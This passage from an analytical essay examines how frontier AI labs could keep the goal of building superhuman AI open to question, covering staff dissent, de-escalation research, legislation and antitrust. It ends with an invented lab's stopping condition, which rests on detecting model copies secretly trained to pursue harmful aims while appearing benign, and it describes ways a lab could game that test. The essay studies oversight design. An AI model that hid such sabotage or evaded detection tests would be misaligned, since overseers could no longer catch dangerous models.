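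The companies' replies were about pace and conditions. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That objection is a good one, because a lab that stopped releasing models but used them to build their successors would still be working towards superintelligence, and outsiders would know less about its progress.

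Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. That seems inconsistent with how often Altman and Amodei talk about catastrophe in public. The employees may mean that their leaders accept the danger in general but don't believe what staff tell them about particular models. Or they may mean only that the leaders heard their concerns and disagreed.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

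On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly given confidential information to an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which said an investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

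The researchers gave their own account eight days later in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the letter and OpenAI's reply. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, the organisation it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail about the reason. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

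Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule about confidential material while doing sincere safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. OpenAI also has a safety reason to guard its secrets, since a careless rival could use them. OpenAI hasn't published what an outsider would need to know to judge the case: what the researchers shared, what their instructions allowed, and how the company had treated similar breaches by staff who weren't working on safety.

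The researchers also feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell how close they are to doing the same, and the easiest way to protect themselves is to say less to everyone. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining the rule with examples, without discussing the three people.

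It is unknown whether open disagreement has declined. About six weeks later, Mills's sources were still willing to talk, which suggests that OpenAI's staff had not gone silent. But the sources spoke anonymously to a journalist, which would also be expected if people had become more afraid to speak under their own names.

### Who stays

Even a lab that never punished dissent could end up with fewer dissenters, because people who doubt the goal are less likely to join and more likely to leave. In February, well before Coxon's departure, Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that some AI experts had quit in protest and that one Anthropic researcher was leaving partly to write poetry.

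Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and 30% of them doubt that it should build superhuman AI. Each year 20% of the doubters leave, compared with 5% of everyone else, and the lab hires nobody:

| Year | Doubters | Others | Doubters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| 1 | 240 | 665 | 27% |
| 2 | 192 | 632 | 23% |
| 3 | 154 | 600 | 20% |
| 4 | 123 | 570 | 18% |
| 5 | 98 | 542 | 15% |

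The doubters' share of the staff halves in five years, although nobody has changed their mind and the lab hasn't fired anyone. A chief executive who surveyed the staff in year five might conclude from the drop that the lab had answered the doubters' worries.

Hiring can matter even more. If this lab grew to 5,000 people by the end of the fifth year, and one in ten new hires was a doubter, doubters would make up about 11% of the staff. Applicants know what a frontier lab does, so most presumably think the work is worth doing, or at least worth doing carefully.

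The example assumes that opinions never change, but in 2026 they did. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". Departures lower the number of doubters between accidents, but frightening evidence can still create new ones. If a bad accident in year five turned a tenth of the others into doubters, the share would jump from 15% to 24%, undoing more than half the effect of five years of departures.

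Which doubters leave also matters. Coxon worked on pre-training, so when he resigned, his lab lost a critic who knew firsthand how its models were made. A lab could keep many doubters on its policy and safety teams and still have hardly any among the people who decide what the next model will be.

### What a change of course would cost employees

Employees who stay have money at stake because labs pay them largely in shares, whose value depends on the company's expected growth. A hypothetical engineer with a $500,000 salary and $4 million in shares would lose $2 million, or four years' salary, if her lab gave up superhuman AI and its value halved. A six-week delay might not change the share price at all. Her shares therefore give her a much stronger reason to oppose a change of goal than to oppose a short pause.

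Two million dollars could bias even an honest engineer when she evaluates a report on whether anyone can control the next model. In experiments by Schultze and colleagues, responsibility for a failing investment biased participants in a similar way.

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a proposal on an online forum, argues that a pause would most disrupt the researchers who advance a lab's models, and that these researchers also have the status to rally their colleagues. They could move to a lab that hadn't paused and take their knowledge with them. The pause would then weaken the careful lab and speed up a less careful one. A lab that foresees this has a reason never to pause, even if it has promised to.

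Under the proposal, a lab would prepare its staff in advance. It could warn them when a pause becomes likely, perhaps using an internal betting market on the question, keep an up-to-date plan of who would do what, and offer paid leave to those who were unhappy. In the discussion, one reader suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project they would join if the company stopped. Perhaps the most important suggestion came from another reader, who proposed paying people mainly in money that keeps its value if the lab stops, not in shares of future profits. A third thought labs should consider buying back the shares that employees already hold.

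The proposal's author admits to knowing almost nothing about how the labs are run, and some readers doubted the plan would work. One objected that a lab that spent its savings on keeping people idle would lose its lead while newcomers learned the same skills elsewhere. Another reader thought the practical problem was smaller than it looked, because software companies reorganise all the time and the people who run the servers don't much care what the servers are doing. Anthropic's decision in November to move more than 100 technical staff to alignment and similar projects supports the second reader's view, at least for a small change. Moving them to safety work permanently, after telling them their shares were worth half as much, would be a much harder test.

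Labs also have business reasons to keep their researchers happy. Axios notes that frequent departures interrupt projects, unsettle colleagues and leave companies paying repeatedly for the same few people. This gives staff some power. In 2023 OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and got their chief executive back within days. Employees could make the same threat to stop a training run, but they would need far more support than the 3.3% of OpenAI's staff who had signed the July letter on its first day. They would also be risking their shares, which the 2023 threat helped to protect.

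### Did the leaders listen?

A defender of the labs could reply that their leaders visibly responded to staff concerns in 2026. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly alongside other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). paddo quotes Amodei as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and Amodei also published his plan for pacing the frontier. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next model.

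The timing makes it hard to say how much of this the staff caused. In June, before the letter, Anthropic had called for a way to pause together. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed both leaders and staff. Coxon's post, which had 169 million views by paddo's count, probably put more pressure on leaders to speak, but they were already moving in that direction.

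The two companies changed their positions on how fast to proceed. Coxon objected to racing towards superintelligence and to private companies making that choice alone. Amodei largely agreed with him, then proposed to continue more slowly and with more help from government. Some of Mills's sources were asking whether to train new frontier models at all. Neither company has published anything showing that its board considered that question.

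OpenAI's board now includes someone who might raise the question of whether to build superhuman general AI. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) introduces a long interview with a researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, left, and recently joined its board. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano said labs should pause further improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. His return shows that someone with serious doubts can leave a lab and later get a vote on its board. But the pause he proposed in the interview would end once labs had that protection, and he would need to persuade other directors to support even a temporary pause.

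## Which arrangements keep the goal open to question

If Christiano wanted OpenAI's board to discuss giving up superhuman AI, he would have to raise it with directors whose company names AGI in its mission. Researchers have tested several procedures that might help in such a discussion. The procedures aim at de-escalation, which means reducing or ending commitment to a failing course of action. There is little evidence for most of them, and some popular ones do badly.

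### Experiments on de-escalation

*Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, describes a 1992 study in which Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared six techniques. Three of them reduced the money that participants put into a failing investment: setting minimum targets beforehand and changing course if the investment missed them, easing participants' worries about having to justify themselves, and telling participants that others would judge them on how they made the decision. Participants who expected to be judged on the results of their first decision invested more, and listing the pros and cons of each option didn't help.

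The finding in favor of judging people on how they decide did not replicate, so a lab's board has less reason to adopt the practice. *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, records a 2021 attempt by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. They followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect, then found none again with more participants and a stronger form of accountability. They tested only accountability, so their results don't count against minimum targets.

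Easing people's worries also has a problem. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) gave 123 employees of an engineering firm a story in which the firm had set aside $100,000 for a sales campaign to win a client. It had spent $60,000, and the client now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Participants could stop, or risk the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering everything. Versions of the story differed in whether the participant or a predecessor had approved the budget, and in whether that decision was described as showing good or poor judgement.

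| Who approved the budget | Continued after praise | Continued after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 21 of 31 | 9 of 29 |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 | 15 of 30 |

People who had approved the budget were about twice as likely to continue after being praised, although the praise was supposed to make it easier for them to stop. The experimenters also described the options differently to the two groups (as saving $40,000 or as accepting a loss of $60,000), so the praise may not explain the whole gap. Still, a director who tells a lab's founders that building AGI was a sensible bet at the time may be encouraging them to continue.

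The experiment only weakly supports changing the decision-maker. A successor was less likely to continue than a manager who had received praise, but not less likely than one who had received criticism. William Boulding and colleagues got a clearer result in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), which tested five ways to help senior executives decide whether to withdraw a failing new product. The two that worked best were bringing in a new person to make the decision and committing the executives at launch to a stopping rule that was already fixed. Rules that the executives wrote for themselves did little, and so did better information. None of the five completely removed the bias toward continuing.

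A new decision-maker helps less if they already like the project. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments in which people who had not made the first decision but preferred the same option invested about as much money as those who had made it. FORRT classes a 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, on handing over the decision, as mixed. The first of its two experiments found no evidence of "temporal stability", which seems to mean that any benefit of a new decision-maker didn't last. The benefit might fade because a newcomer who reinvests once then has a past decision to defend.

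Dividing the decisions also has a drawback. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment on companies where one superior approves a project and another decides whether to continue it. Subordinates then have less reason to build a reputation for honest forecasts, so they may understate the costs at the start.

People seem to put less into a failing course when they have somewhere else to invest. Pala and colleagues cite a 1986 laboratory study by Bruce McCain among the evidence for this. In their own experiment, students who had backed a supermarket's discount strategy learned that it was failing and could then invest up to €1 million more. Those who got no help invested €624,000 on average. Those given a diagram of how the main factors affected one another invested €433,000, and those given a plain list of the factors invested €489,000. The difference between the diagram and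 list groups was not statistically significant.

### Stopping conditions and reviews of the goal

Boulding's result casts doubt on the promises that labs have made so far, including Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause and Amodei's sentence about stopping, because the labs wrote them themselves. An outsider would have to write the rule, or at least settle it before the lab's leaders had a model they wanted to keep. A stopping condition can put the goal in question only if it requires the lab to give up superhuman AI, since waiting for better safeguards changes only the conditions for building it.

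Pala and colleagues also draw on Boulding's work to argue that managers who believe they can control the uncertainties keep escalating. This applies well to the labs. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" and writes that the size of the risks is "something we could change with our actions". He may be right, but someone who believes this can always treat a bad result as a reason to work harder on safety rather than to stop.

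The most direct way to question the goal is to schedule regular reviews of it, for instance by having outsiders ask every two years whether the lab should still be trying to build superhuman AI. The experiments suggest that it isn't enough to choose reviewers who had no part in founding the lab. A successor who joined because of AGI will probably share the founders' preference. It would be better to choose some reviewers who have argued against building AGI and some who have no public view, and to ask them Grove's question about what a newcomer would do. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Foundation could commission such a review now.

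Reviewers also need a real alternative to consider. Before each review, the lab could prepare a costed plan for a business in specialised tools, including what its staff would do. The reviewers should then choose between that plan and the plan to keep building. If they voted only on whether to authorise further work, building might look like the active option, and Feldman and Wong found that this framing makes people more willing to continue.

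*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the fullest design for an organisation that can turn back. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has taken over AGI development, and draws on interviews with experts to suggest how to run the project. One of the main priorities is to "maintain optionality", which means the leaders should be able to turn away from rapid AGI development if they find compelling evidence that they can't do it safely.

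Several features would support that choice. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to refuse the project permission to train a new model. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks would not be judging their own work. Staff who dissented would get a ruling on their objection, and someone else could present it for them to keep them anonymous. The project would also have plans ready in case it found an unacceptable risk. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

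The report's recommendation to keep the option of "abandoning the goal of quickly building AGI" is ambiguous, because a project that went on to build AGI slowly would also comply. A board of technical experts would also come largely from the small group of people who have spent their careers on AI. According to Schulz-Hardt's findings, their preferences matter more than whether they launched the project.

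### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators. In his September essay, Amodei gave them the job of checking whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess whether its models and training methods are sound. Karpf (2026) attacks this passage in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government makes them.

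His other objection concerns pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees they work beside earn, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who writes that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

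METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in shows that evaluators can work without a lab's money, but also that wanting future invitations can create the kind of dependence Karpf describes. A levy on all frontier labs could pay evaluators' salaries, and a rule could bar them from working for a lab for some years after they stop evaluating, but both measures need a government.

As at OpenAI, the evaluators are not asked to review the goal, so they can affect only the conditions of development and perhaps its pace. They would still be very useful to anyone reviewing it, since an outsider who can read a lab's records is the best person to check whether the lab has met a stopping condition.

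### State laws and proposed legislation

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires labs to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $1 million about every eight minutes. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the law will be the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

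These duties govern how a lab builds, and a lab can meet them all without ever defending its decision to build. They could still help someone question that decision. A lab could put a stopping condition in the framework it must publish, and outsiders would notice if the lab later removed it. In a June essay, Amodei listed transparency laws among the measures that "preserve optionality" for governments, but added that they were not enough.

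His November proposals, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), go much further. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block releases and internal training that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Labs would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.

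The waiting period affects only pace, and probably not by much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate on a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It also estimates that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In September, Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two".

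The delay is so short because researchers don't stop during the wait. They carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research one and a half times as fast as the one before. In a 60-day wait, the lab does work that the new model would have done in 40 days, so it loses 20 days. Over six generations it loses 120. (These numbers are invented, though the total happens to be close to Gould and Bostock's.)

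Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, gets similar figures from the group's model. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at only two or three days, but thinks that is slightly too low. All these estimates come from one model of a process nobody has observed, so they are better evidence of why short waits achieve little than of the exact size of the delay.

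Olle Häggström, a mathematician, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After the 14-day offer, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been more accurate than 50, though his own advice was to stop the car.

The power to block training is more important than the wait. An agency that concluded nobody could control superhuman AI could refuse every application to train it, and no lab could overrule the agency by rewriting a policy. In practice, every company the law covered would have to give up the goal. But this depends on when the agency could act. A much narrower draft bill that Anthropic had reportedly shown lawmakers in October limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according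 to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Evidence that control methods were slowly falling behind would not show an imminent risk until it was too late.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have obeyed the rules, a position Mowshowitz quotes with approval. Liability makes a lab more careful about accidents it would survive, but it does very little to prevent human extinction, because no one would be alive to bring a claim.

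None of this is law yet. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have called for a bill, but the White House may resist one, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further.

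### Agreements and competition law

If the labs all agreed to give up superhuman AI, each would lose its best reason for continuing. But American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement not to build a better product could easily count as one.

An agreement among labs to delay superhuman AI might violate antitrust law even if its purpose were safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society and rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. The Justice Department had earlier accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and settled with them in 1969. A court might treat the labs differently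 because they would be delaying a technology that might kill people, rather than one that would have protected them, but a lab's lawyers couldn't promise that.

Competition law doesn't stop a lab from slowing down alone, and it generally lets rivals lobby the government together. It is an obstacle to safety agreements between labs, but a willing government could remove that obstacle fairly quickly. Congress could exempt such an agreement, and the Defense Production Act already lets officials arrange some voluntary agreements between companies and gives those companies a defence against competition claims.

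Anthropic has said it will bring governments, researchers and rival companies together to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Such an agreement would address the pace of development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei cites in his November essay, addresses the conditions of development by encouraging labs to admit outside evaluators.

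States could go further than companies because they can bind every lab on their territory. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants to prevent anyone from building AI that threatens human existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. An agreement on those terms would apply to the goal of building superhuman AI itself.

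So far the two countries have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. An agreement to stop would also need a way to detect cheating. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government project start developing one early, perhaps by building controls into AI chips. If nobody has done that work by the time someone proposes an agreement, the lack of any way to check compliance will be a good argument against it.

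### A stopping condition for an invented lab

Larkfield is an imaginary lab that wants to build superhuman general AI. Its directors accept that they should give up this goal if methods for spotting dangerous models fail to keep pace with the models. Because self-written rules did little in Boulding's experiments, they ask an outside institute to draft the condition for giving it up.

The institute proposes a test in which outside testers take 100 copies of Larkfield's newest model and secretly train 50 of them to pursue a harmful aim while appearing to behave well. Larkfield's safety staff then have to pick out the 50.

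| Part | First draft |
|---|---|
| Finding | How many of the 50 sabotaged copies the staff miss |
| Threshold | Six or more, for two generations of models in a row |
| Judge | A panel of five people from outside Larkfield |
| Deadline | The panel rules within 60 days of the end of training |
| Consequence | Larkfield stops training more capable general models and adopts another aim |
| Amendment | The board can change the condition by a two-thirds vote |

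The first thing a lab would say about a bad result is that it was unlucky. The institute can answer this before the test by working out how often luck would produce one. If each miss is independent of the others:

| Share of sabotaged copies the staff would miss in the long run | Chance of six or more misses in one test | Chance in two tests in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 38% | 15% |
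| 20% | 95% | 91% |

A lab that is good at catching saboteurs will almost never have to stop by accident, and one that misses a fifth of them will almost certainly have to. For labs in between, luck matters a good deal. The figures also assume that the testers use many different methods. If all 50 copies hide in the same way, the staff may catch either all of them or none.

Larkfield could cheat by accusing all 100 copies, which would give it no misses. So the finding needs a second limit, such as no more than five false accusations. The lab could also study the testers' old tricks and become excellent at the test without getting any better at finding real dangers. To prevent this, the testers would have to invent new tricks each time, keep them secret until the panel had ruled, and earn a bonus for every faulty copy the lab missed. Even then, a fail is stronger evidence than a pass, because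 a fault that testers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training.

The words "two generations" leave a loophole, because Larkfield can call its next model an update. Labs' own safety rules already use a better trigger, which is growth in effective compute, the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for improvements in method. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, in 2025 OpenAI planned to run its safety tests whenever a model's effective compute doubled, while Anthropic used a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind a sixfold one. Larkfield could take the test at every doubling, and embedded evaluators could count the doublings from its records. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends that a project be required to report a danger well before it reaches the level that requires a pause. Under such a rule, three misses might oblige Larkfield to tell the panel and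 begin preparing to stop.

If Larkfield chooses and pays the five judges, it will probably find five who favor building AGI. A court or a group of universities could appoint them instead, for fixed terms, with salaries from a fund Larkfield filled in advance. None of them should own shares in a lab or work for one within five years of leaving. The appointing body should ask candidates what they think of building superhuman AI and avoid choosing five who agree.

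Larkfield can easily evade the deadline by handing over the copies late or saying that the staff need more time. The condition could treat the lack of a result by day 60 as a failure. It should also keep the new model out of research until the panel rules. Otherwise Larkfield could use the model to build its successor in the meantime.

More money would go into evading the consequence than into evading any other part of the condition. Larkfield could sell the model to a rival, as Ørsted sold its oil fields, or continue the work in a subsidiary. It could also relabel the next general model as a medical tool. The condition would therefore have to cover affiliates and sales, and define a general model by what it can do. It should also specify whether "stops" means that day or after the current training run. DuPont's pledge left that kind of timing open. None of this will work if Larkfield can't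 afford to comply, so the condition should require the company to keep an up-to-date plan for another business. McCain's work suggests that having an alternative also makes it easier to choose to stop.

The amendment rule in the first draft would defeat all the others, because a board that didn't like the result could vote the condition away, much as Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. A better rule would require the panel's consent and a year's notice, and forbid changes between the start of a test and the ruling. Larkfield could also put the condition in a contract with a state attorney general, as OpenAI did with some of its commitments in California, so that the attorney general could sue to enforce it. The rules should also cover when to lift the ban. The panel might do so if a new detection method passed three tests in a row, each run by testers who hadn't worked on the earlier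 ones.

Larkfield's staff could still resign and immediately start another lab. A contract with one company can't prevent that; only a law covering every lab could.

### Objections to binding a lab early

A rule written in 2027 may look foolish by 2029. Anthropic found that its early tests could neither establish danger nor rule it out. Pala and colleagues argue that fixing a stopping condition in advance discourages people from working out what has gone wrong. Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough to avoid contested judgements.

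These are good reasons to write amendment rules carefully and to check that the test works before anyone relies on it. They are weaker reasons to leave the decision to the lab's later judgement, because that judgement will rest on the same immature science, and by then the lab will have a valuable model at stake. A softer rule could also meet the objection. Six misses could trigger a review by the panel, with power to end the work, instead of ending it automatically. This would make the outcome less certain but give the panel a chance to notice that the rule was wrong.

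Larkfield also faces the counterfactual argument, since its rivals may carry on without it. It could promise to stop after failing the test only if every other frontier lab had accepted the same condition. No lab would then have to commit before the others, though one refusal would leave them all free to continue. If the labs negotiated these promises with one another, they would need protection from competition law. A failed test would be useful even if Larkfield didn't stop, as long as it had to publish the result. Governments would learn from the lab's own test that its methods weren't keeping up, which is better evidence than a chief executive's warning.

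### Whether labs should set the rules at all

Karpf thinks the labs should not shape their own regulation, however good their intentions. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says that Amodei's plans all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the commission could already do much more to hold the industry responsible for harm.

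Karpf is right that a rule does little to constrain a lab that can cancel it. The November proposals answer part of his September criticism. He had said that Amodei trusted the industry to regulate itself, but Amodei now argues against self-regulation and wants the government to be able to block training. Enforcement after a harm, which Karpf favours, has the same weakness as liability, and it doesn't settle whether anyone should build superhuman AI. To settle that question, a government would need measurements from inside the labs, so arrangements like Larkfield's would be useful to it even if it made the final decision itself.

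David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the November plan from the other side, calling it "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, usually by making it harder for newcomers to compete. Amodei had acknowledged in his September essay that people accuse Anthropic of this when it calls for regulation.

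The charge of regulatory capture is plausible for some of the plan. Anthropic can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than a start-up can, and it already does much of what the law would require. The plan would apply only to frontier labs, which limits the burden on small companies, except those trying to catch up. The waiting period is harder to explain as capture, because the lab with the strongest model loses the most by not using it.

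What the rules allow the government to do matters more than whether the motive is regulatory capture. Anthropic would be well served by a law that always let it continue after more tests. But its main project could end if an agency could permanently refuse to let anyone train superhuman AI, on evidence that fell short of an imminent catastrophe. Explicitly asking Congress to give an agency that power would be a good answer to Sacks.
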